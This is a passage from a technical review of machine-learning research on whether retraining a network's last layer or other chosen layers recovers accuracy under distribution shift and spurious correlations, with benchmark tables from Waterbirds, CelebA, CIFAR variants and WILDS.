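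The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among ten participants, either evenly or very unevenly. After training, they froze the features and tried two heads. One was a new linear head trained on the full training set. The other was the original head, trained for five more passes over 200 images, 20 from each class. Most of their networks were sparse, with 99.9 per cent of the weights set to zero during local training, but they repeated the test on ordinary dense networks.

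| Network | Division of data | Original head | Retrained on 200 images | New head, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Even | 68.3% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Sparse | Uneven | 43.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Dense | Even | 74.2% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| Dense | Uneven | 49.9% | 60.7% | 65.8% |

Training a new last layer on the full training set shrank the accuracy gap between even and uneven training from 25.2 to 3.8 points in the sparse networks and from 24.3 to 8.4 in the dense ones. Averaging had therefore preserved much of the information about the classes, although the features were somewhat worse.

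The results with 200 images are harder to interpret. Retraining raised accuracy by more than 10 points after uneven training, but the evenly trained networks, which serve as a same-task control, lost 2.4 points (sparse) and 11.5 points (dense). The two dense networks then differed by only 2.0 points, which would suggest that their features were almost equally good. With the full training set they differed by 8.4 points, so the small sample had probably limited the accuracy of both heads and hidden much of the difference between the features. In the sparse networks, the small sample instead overstated the difference, which was 12.6 points with 200 images and only 3.8 with the full set.

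A large training set does not guarantee a good fit either. In a small ResNet trained on evenly divided data, the new head scored 54.0 per cent and the original 59.7. The original head was also linear, so the new one had not reached the best linear solution for the original task. The new head's score after uneven training, 49.4 per cent, probably understates how useful those features are too.

### Where better features still help

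Later work confirms that a new last layer can recover a lot of accuracy, but it does not support the broader idea that feature learning is no longer a bottleneck. *Last Layer Retraining of Selectively Sampled Wild Data Improves Performance* (Yang, 2023) tested several datasets and training algorithms and found that retraining the last layer on a small number of labelled examples significantly improved accuracy on natural out-of-distribution data.

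The Art results show that better features can further raise the accuracy a new last layer reaches. With 80 per cent of the Art images, a new last layer reached 78.1 per cent on the averaged network's features and 74.7 per cent on those of a single fine-tuned network, so improving the features from ordinary fine-tuning could add at least 3.4 points. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) also treats features as a possible limit on accuracy. It finds that ordinary training learns both misleading and reliable cues, but may learn too little about the reliable ones when misleading cues dominate the data. A training method that learned a richer set of features improved performance on new distributions.

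Results from before 2022 already suggested that the answer depends on the data. Galstyan and colleagues divided the error on an unseen domain into four parts:

- error that the network already makes on its training domains;
- additional error that remains even with a head fitted to the unseen domain;
- additional error from requiring one head to serve both old and new domains;
- additional error from using the original head instead of the best shared one.

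Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a shared head, so their test measures the last part but cannot separate the two parts before it. On coloured digits, Galstyan and colleagues found that a head fitted to the unseen domain made almost no errors, while the original networks usually misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images. This result agrees with the 2022 diagnosis that the features are adequate.

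The tissue images gave the opposite result. For the methods that performed well, the largest part of the error remained even with a head fitted to the unseen hospital, although the size of this part varied greatly between training runs. A network trained end to end from random weights on the original three hospitals misclassified 28.7 per cent of patches from one unseen hospital. A linear head trained on the same three hospitals, using frozen ImageNet features, misclassified only 7.0 per cent. The two networks also differed in architecture, and only one had ImageNet pretraining, so the features learned in end-to-end training may not explain the whole difference.

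## When a classifier relies on a misleading cue, has it also learned the right one?

A network can fail even without a change of domain if its training data contain a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in those data but not in general. On the standard tests, the features of networks that rely on such a cue usually also encode the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing only the last layer, a procedure they call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). How much of the right cue a network learned from the misleading data is harder to determine, because pretraining and the data used to fit the new last layer also contribute to the result.

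### Birds on the wrong background

The most common test is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of places, and the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird.

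| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers in an order that does not match their group names. Read literally, their list makes waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the 56 images in the smallest group show waterbirds on land. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives a full breakdown that agrees with the table above.

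A classifier that used only the background would get 95 per cent of the training images right and every mismatched image wrong. Average accuracy hides these errors, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on its worst group. It classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

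### Replacing the head

DFR has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the ordinary way, without correcting for group sizes.
2. Discard the last layer, and compute the features of a held-out set of images with labels for both the bird and the background.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group in this set, and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups. The background now says nothing about the bird.
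4. Fit a new linear head to the features of these images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights of the ten heads.

For two classes, the new head minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · g(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here g(xᵢ) is the list of features for image i, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and w and b are the head's weights and bias. The first sum is the usual logistic loss. The second penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, which removes their features from the prediction. The experimenter chooses the penalty's strength λ by fitting the head on half of the held-out set and testing it on the other half.

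On Waterbirds, the penalty matters because the head is trained on 2,048 features with only about 500 balanced images. Without the penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 87.7 per cent instead of 92.9.

The images used to refit the head should also be new to the network. When the same researchers used a balanced subset of the original training images, the score on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, was 80.7 per cent instead of 88.3. The network had already fitted those images, so their features no longer resembled those of new images from the same groups.

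### Results on four benchmarks

On CelebA, the network predicts whether a person is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so gender becomes a misleading cue. The other two benchmarks use text and the language model BERT. On MultiNLI, BERT predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. On CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the misleading cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

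The table compares DFR with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed. Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and it needs group labels for all the training data.

| Benchmark | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Worst group, group DRO | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
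| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

With group DRO as the reference, the new head closed the whole gap on Waterbirds and CivilComments, 41.4 of 42.0 points on CelebA and 8.8 of 11.8 on MultiNLI. The comparison slightly favours DFR because it fits its head to the held-out data, while group DRO uses those data only to choose settings. Average accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue is useful, so a head that does not use the cue loses some accuracy.

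If ordinary training learned poor features, a method that trains the whole network to avoid the cue should learn better ones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting new heads to networks trained each way. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8 per cent on the worst group, and group DRO, one of the specialised methods, scored 90.6. With new heads, the scores were 91.1 and 90.0. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had new heads. A new head also did not improve the best group DRO networks on most datasets, so group DRO seems to have helped mainly by finding better weights for the last layer.

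One of the six datasets contained chest X-rays, in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, which indicates treatment rather than disease. Training a new head often brought no improvement on this dataset. Izmailov and colleagues take this as evidence that the original head already weighted the features correctly, but the result would be the same if the features lacked the information a better head would need.

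### Removing the backgrounds

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues changed the images rather than the head. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of images, then tested them on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images without backgrounds |
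|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row included no birds on the wrong background. The network did badly when the backgrounds conflicted with the birds, but on images without backgrounds it was within 1.5 points of a network trained only on birds. It kept its original head, so balanced retraining data can't explain this result.

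The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between scenery and birds, yet it lost 20 points on images with scenery. Backgrounds can therefore lower accuracy just by being unfamiliar, and not every point lost on the full images is due to a learned shortcut.

The researchers then reversed the task, so the network had to name the background and the bird became the misleading cue. When birds and backgrounds matched perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1 per cent on full images and 92.7 per cent with the birds removed. The network had therefore used the bird to predict the background, as it had used the background in the original task.

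The network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to process the two almost separately and add them up in the last layer. This may be why a new linear head works so well here, since new weights in that layer can reduce one and keep the other.

### Why training learns both cues

Training reduces the error by strengthening anything that helps to predict the label, so a useful cue can grow even when a stronger one exists. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. Each artificial input contains a noise patch and a second patch built from two patterns:

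x₁ = y · s₁ · v₁ + y · s₂ · v₂

The label y is +1 or −1, v₁ is the reliable pattern, and v₂ is the misleading one. When the sign s₁ is −1, which happens with probability α, v₁ points to the wrong label. Likewise, v₂ points to the wrong label when the sign s₂ is −1, which happens with probability β. The probability α is the same in every environment, but β varies, so v₂ is unreliable on new data.

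In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.25, and β is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, so the reliable pattern is right 75 per cent of the time and the misleading one 85 per cent on average. At the start of training, when the network's output is near zero, each pattern's weight grows at a rate proportional to how much more often the pattern is right than wrong. This difference is 1 − 2α = 0.5 for the reliable pattern and, using the average β, 1 − 2β = 0.7 for the misleading one, so both weights grow, but the misleading one grows faster. The theorem extends this result to all of training, for linear units and enough data, whenever α is larger than the average β and all the error rates are below one half.

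A network can learn both patterns and still fail completely when they conflict. In this example, the best way to combine them on the training data is to weight each by its log-odds of being right, which is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the reliable pattern and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the misleading one. The misleading pattern therefore determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, and a head with these weights misclassifies every image in which only the misleading pattern points to the wrong label.

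The theorem fits the benchmarks only loosely. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background matches the label 95 per cent of the time, so the misleading cue is less reliable than the bird and the theorem's condition does not hold. Networks may favour backgrounds because backgrounds are easier to recognise, but the theorem's model gives both patterns equal strength and leaves out ease of learning.

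The model also keeps the second layer fixed, so it has no head to retrain. If the units are linear, all those feeding the same output receive the same update at each step and learn the same mixture of the two patterns. A new head could then separate the patterns only through differences left over from the random starting weights. The paper also analyses non-linear units, whose updates can differ. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues still wrote that there is no substantial theoretical justification for assuming that ordinary training learns both cues.

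### When the features fall short

The stronger the misleading cue, the less a classifier may need to learn the right one. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this on ColorMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in five colours. They trained a small network from random weights to sort the digits into five pairs (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), each of which usually had its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

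| Images with the usual colour | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any link between colour and digit scored 94.5 per cent. The features account for 2.9 points of the gap from this score when 95 per cent of the images have the usual colour, and for 17.2 points when all of them do.

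A harder test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more complex picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture, which determined the label, was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A new head then reached about 99 per cent on the bottom digits and also did well on clothing, but it did poorly on vehicles.

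As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted new heads for the lower pictures. These heads scored 92.5 per cent on digits, 92.1 on clothing and 61.4 on vehicles, where guessing would give 50. With the perfect cue, networks trained on both halves did about as well as this control on clothing and vehicles, and clearly better only on digits. The good score on clothing is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned anything about clothing from its training images, since features learned from 0s and 1s gave nearly as good a score.

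When the top digit matched in 99 per cent of images, the new heads beat the control on all three kinds of image and came close to networks trained on the lower halves alone. One conflicting image in a hundred was enough for the network to learn the right cue. When the top digit always matches, the data gives no way to tell which half is the right cue.

Texture is a more natural case. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its surface rather than its outline. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network's shape bias is the share of these images that it classifies by shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 per cent by fitting a new head on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset that keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. A network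 trained entirely on Stylized ImageNet reached 81.4 per cent, so the new head closed only 12.6 points of the 60.0-point gap.

The shortfall is much smaller when the training data are a mixture of ordinary and stylised images. Full training then gave a shape bias of 34.7 per cent and a new head 30.6, so the new head achieved 9.2 of the 13.3 points gained by full training. A higher shape bias also came with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, which was 76.0 per cent for the original network, 65.1 for the one with a new head fitted to stylised images, and 60.3 for the network trained only on stylised images.

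### What pretraining and balanced data contribute

The networks in the Waterbirds experiments had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned features of birds before being trained on images with misleading backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new head to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it scored 88.2 per cent on the worst group. Training the network on Waterbirds before fitting the new head raised the score only to 92.9 per cent. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird, scored 94.0 per cent without training on Waterbirds and 94.3 per cent with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning.

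Kirichenko and colleagues found that, without pretraining, a new head raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9 per cent to only 53.9. This may reflect the dataset's small size (4,795 images) as much as the effect of the misleading cue. CelebA is more informative because it has far more images. There, a new head on a network trained from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent, while a new head on ImageNet features alone reached 73.1.

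The new head is also trained on balanced data that the original network was not trained on. To test how much this data helps on its own, Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the main training set and trained all the layers on the balanced held-out images. The table compares the worst-group accuracies with those of DFR.

| Starting weights | Data for the features | Data for the head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
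|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Original, then frozen | Balanced | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained | Balanced | Balanced | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Random | Original, then frozen | Balanced | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Random | Balanced | Balanced | 35.6% | 77.8% |

With pretraining, the original, misleading data improved the result by only about 4 points on each benchmark. Without pretraining, they improved it by 7 points on CelebA. The rise from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA is therefore a poor measure of what the network had learned from those data, because a pretrained network that had never seen them came within 4 points of the same score.

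The original training data needed few, if any, counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups from the data used to train the features, and used images or texts from those groups only when fitting the new head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9 to 89.9 per cent on Waterbirds, from 21.7 to 89.0 on CelebA, from 66.0 to 73.0 on MultiNLI and from 8.4 to 66.5 on CivilComments.

Later work confirms that retraining the head helps mainly when the data used to fit it are better balanced. Some earlier studies had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was a side effect of how features cluster during training, but their measurements did not support this. They then varied the rare groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the common ones, both in the training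 data and in the data for the new head. The new head clearly beat ordinary training only when its data were better balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a whole network trained at the same balance, especially on CivilComments.

These results are consistent with the claim that the features hold the right cue, since a new linear head can only use what the features provide. They also suggest that the original head had no particular defect. A new head fitted to equally skewed data makes similar mistakes, because the misleading cue helps predict the labels in such data.

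*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which examines DFR and other correction methods, warns that there may be very few examples for a balanced dataset when data are scarce and the misleading cue is strong.

### What the new head still responds to

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. Because the dataset had no malignant lesions with patches, the researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant images to get a balanced set.

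| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7 per cent. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group, and by that definition it rose by 13.3 points.

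With the new head, accuracy was higher on images with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. If the network's predictions did not depend on patches, accuracy should not differ this way unless the lesions in the patched images were easier to classify. One possible explanation is that the pasted patches look slightly different from real ones. The researchers used the same pasting method for the retraining and test images, so the new head could have learned that a pasted patch means cancer.

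Le and colleagues used activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, to check whether the classifier still relied on patches after retraining. In some images, the patch still contributed, though less than the lesion. Retraining had set 96 per cent of the new head's weights to zero, which removed features that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining features responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and otherwise responded to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

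Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the remaining reliance by intervention instead. They used two-part images with a handwritten digit as the misleading cue and a CIFAR-10 picture as the object to classify. They replaced one part with the same part of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. Averaged over images, the object's share of the response is

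E(object) / (E(object) + E(cue))

where E is the size of the change after replacing that part.

| Network | Object's share of the response |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% |
| New linear head | 81.6% |
| New head with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| New head and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New head and attention in place of averaging | 95.2% |
| Trained without the misleading correlation | 95.6% |

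The new linear head closed 11.7 points of the 25.7-point gap between the original network and the one trained without the correlation, so the digit still had a lot of influence. Chew and Wang trace this to the step just before the head, where the network averages each feature from the last convolutional layer over many positions in the image. Before averaging, most positions responded either to the digit or to the object. Averaging combined these responses into a single number for each feature, and no linear head could separate them within that number.

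They therefore replaced the averaging with a small attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position, and trained it together with the new head on balanced data. The object's share rose to 95.2 per cent, almost the same as in the network trained without the misleading correlation. The module's greater flexibility compared with a linear head probably does not explain the gain on its own, since an extra layer after the averaging added only 1.4 points. The lower layers had kept the two cues apart, but the experiment could show this only by replacing the averaging step as well as the head.

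## Which layers should be frozen and which retrained?

Which layers are best to retrain depends on how the new data differs from the old, how much new data there is, and what data the network was first trained on. A test that retrains only the last layer can therefore make a network's features look worse than they are.

### A classifier on every layer

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Arnas Uselis and Seong Joon Oh measured the effect of where the cut between frozen and retrained layers is made. They froze trained networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. They count eight layers in a ResNet below the original head. Fitting a new classifier to layer 8 is ordinary last-layer retraining, as in Deep Feature Reweighting. A classifier on layer 6 does not use layers 7 and 8, so the result is a shorter network.

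In one condition, the classifiers were trained on labelled images from the new distribution. The table shows how many percentage points better the best earlier layer did than the last layer when these images were plentiful.

| Dataset | What changes | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Colour no longer predicts the label | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | Noise, blur and other corruption | +6.3 | +1.3 |
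| CIFAR-100C | The same, with 100 classes | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | Balance of groups, with several misleading cues | +6.3 | – |

On CMNIST, an experimenter who retrained only the ResNet's last layer would attribute 16.8 points of the generalisation gap to the features, even though a linear classifier on an earlier layer can recover those points. In the vision transformers, the choice of layer made little difference.

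These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the last layer had only one score. This bias can't explain a lead of 16.8 points, but it could explain a lead of 1. In another comparison, where the researchers chose the layer without the test images, its lead was 3.2 points on MultiCelebA (79.6 against 76.4 per cent), 1.1 on CelebA and 0.1 on Waterbirds.

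Earlier layers had a larger advantage when the classifiers trained on less data. With at most 3 per cent of the available OOD images used for training, the advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. However, Uselis and Oh used the remaining images to choose the layer, so the experiment still needed many labels.

### Without new training data

In the other condition, the classifiers trained only on the data the network had already learned from. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

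| Dataset | Original head | New classifier on the last layer | New classifier on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | – | 20.8% | 46.0% |

On CelebA, a classifier on an earlier layer came within about 6 points of the 88.3 per cent that Deep Feature Reweighting reached with balanced images, even though the classifier's training images still had the misleading link between gender and hair colour. The leads were smaller on the other datasets, at 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10C, 1 to 3 on CIFAR-100C, and 0.3 to 2 on four altered versions of ImageNet.

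Uselis and Oh call this condition "zero-shot", but they still used labelled OOD images to choose the layer and the training settings. For the ImageNet versions, they used the test images. In-distribution images would not have worked for choosing the layer, because accuracy on them usually peaks at or near the last layer. Choosing the settings on OOD images may also explain why a new classifier on the last layer beat the original head, even though both were trained on the same data.

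The researchers suggest that earlier layers respond less to a shift. For each group of images, they compared the average distance between training and test images with the average distance among the training images. For rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, the two averages differed most at the last layer. But blond men in the test set are much like those in the training set, so the researchers also raise the possibility that the network memorised its few examples instead.

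### Checks on size and form

Earlier layers of a ResNet produce more numbers per image, which could give their classifiers an unfair advantage. To test this, Uselis and Oh reduced the features of every layer to 512 numbers, keeping the directions in which the features varied most. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10C for classifiers trained on OOD images.

| Layer of ResNet-18 | Numbers per image | Accuracy with all of them | Accuracy with 512 |
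|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6's lead over layer 8 fell only from 5.4 to 4.7 points. Layer 5's lead fell from 4.4 to 1.5 points, so most of it came from size.

The last layer might also hold the missing information in a form that a linear classifier can't use, so the researchers repeated the test using a small network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. On CIFAR-10C, this raised the accuracy obtained from ResNet-18's last layer only slightly, from 70.3 to 71.0 per cent, still well below the 75.7 per cent from layer 6. A larger classifier might extract more, but the form of the information does not seem to be the main obstacle.

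### Why later layers lose information

A classifier only needs to tell its training classes apart, so its later layers can discard all other information. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that this splits deep image networks into two parts. The lower layers, called the extractor, build features from which a linear probe can predict the class. The upper layers, called the tunnel, compress those features and add little accuracy.

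Masarczyk and colleagues trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that probes reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy by layer 7. In the layers above, called the tunnel, the number of directions in which the features varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes. They also fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the network had never learned. Accuracy on these classes fell inside the tunnel, and the best layer was usually the last one before it. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel, which still began at layer 4.

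The compression resembles neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class shrink towards the class average while the averages of different classes spread apart. For classes i and j, one measure of collapse is

V = (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

where μ is a class's average feature vector and Var is the average squared distance of its images from that vector. A lower value means more collapse. Uselis and Oh found the lowest values at the last layer of ResNet-18, on corrupted images as well as clean ones. Collapse clearly harms a new task that divides a class into smaller ones, because the features no longer record the differences. It may also prevent recovery from corruption. If the network places a blurred cat among the dogs, later layers may remove the details that could have corrected the mistake.

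Later layers can also fit patterns that hold only in the training data. Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with some labels shuffled. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and recorded the change in loss. The early layers had generally reduced the loss on both training and test data. The deeper layers had mainly reduced the training loss, and resetting them usually lowered the test loss. The deeper layers reduced the training loss more when more labels were wrong.

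The upper layers can still matter. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel to its starting weights, their network performed much worse. The two experiments used different architectures and different numbers of wrong labels. Wang and Yang also measured loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and can fall without any gain in accuracy. Their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

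### Where the tunnel is weak or absent

*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 networks with 8,604 linear probes. In 39 networks, a probe on the last layer had less than 80 per cent of the out-of-distribution accuracy of a probe on the best layer. It reached 95 per cent in only four.

The training data had a strong influence. Networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of their images kept an average of 78 per cent of the best accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for networks trained without them. More classes and sharper images also weakened the tunnel, while more images per class had a relatively small effect. Network design mattered too. An 11-layer network kept 89 per cent of the best accuracy, while a 17-layer network from the same family kept 69 per cent.

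Most of these networks were small or trained on limited data. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Harun and colleagues conclude that sufficiently varied training data can remove the tunnel. This fits the small leads that Uselis and Oh found on the ImageNet versions. It may also explain the large leads on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the networks finished training on only two classes, although Harun and colleagues did not study data with misleading cues.

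They also found that the upper layers do more than compress. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes, then on another 50. When they combined the lower layers from the first stage with the upper layers from the second, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 74.4 to 54.3 per cent. The upper layers had therefore learned something specific to each task.

### Retraining one block at a time

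In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the whole network and trained one block of layers further on a small set of labelled images from the new distribution. All other layers stayed frozen, including those above the block, which a classifier on an earlier layer would discard. The block started from its trained weights, so the experiment avoided the random restart that harms some cut networks.

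The experiments compared fine-tuning each block alone with fine-tuning the whole network on seven datasets. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the same broad classes but change their members, for example by showing different kinds of vegetable. CIFAR-Flip keeps the same images but reverses the numbering of the labels.

| Dataset | Change | No retraining | All layers | Best block | Position of the best block |
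|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C | Corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | Members of classes | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle or later |
| Entity-30 | Members of classes | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle or later |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | 0.0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Misleading cue | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
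| CelebA | Misleading cue | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

Retraining only the best block has a clearer lead over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-Flip than on Living-17, where the lead is well within the noise. The type of change predicts which block is best more consistently than it predicts the size of the lead.

Retraining only the last layer can be a poor test for a change in the members of classes, because retraining a different layer may recover much more accuracy. In a version of the Living-17 experiment with CLIP's vision transformer, accuracy was 65.6 per cent before retraining. Retraining the last layer raised it by 7.0 points to 72.6 per cent, retraining all layers raised it to 77.3, and retraining one middle block raised it by 20.5 points to 86.1.

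The retraining sets were small, from 400 to 5,000 images in the seven main experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing to this scarcity. On CIFAR-10C, the advantage of retraining only the first block over full fine-tuning shrank as they added images. They expect retraining more layers to work better when data is plentiful.

The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also matters. The table shows accuracy, again for CLIP's vision transformers, on two datasets from *WILDS*: tissue patches from a new hospital and satellite images from Africa. SGD is plain gradient descent, and AdamW adapts the step size for each weight.

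| Layers retrained | Tissue, SGD | Tissue, AdamW | Satellite, SGD | Satellite, AdamW | Satellite, AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| First step (embedding) | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
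| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

The SGD results fit the pattern. Hospitals differ in how their images look, which favours retraining the first step, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which favours retraining later blocks. With AdamW, the original network was already so accurate on tissue that it hardly mattered which layers were retrained. In the larger satellite model, retraining everything did as well as retraining any part.

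Finding the best block this way takes one training run per block and held-out labels from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs only one run. They divided the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and made larger updates to layers with a higher ratio. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached only 87.7 per cent, against 93.8 for the best block.

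Freezing can matter even more when the new images have no labels. In one test, the researchers updated a network on a stream of corrupted ImageNet images, using a method that makes the network's predictions more decisive across altered copies of each image. Accuracy was 46.5 per cent without updates, 49.0 per cent when only the first block could change, and 1.8 per cent when all layers could change.

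### Why the best block depends on the change

Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of the pattern for a two-layer network,

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

where B holds the weights of the first layer, v those of the last, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. The original weights B₀ and v₀ solve the original task perfectly.

Suppose a corruption turns each input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and leaves the labels unchanged. Replacing the first layer's weight matrix B₀ with B₀A⁻¹ undoes the corruption, since B₀A⁻¹Ax = B₀x, and the last layer can stay as it is. Retraining only the last layer may fail, because the corruption may have moved the relevant information into a direction of the input that B₀ ignores.

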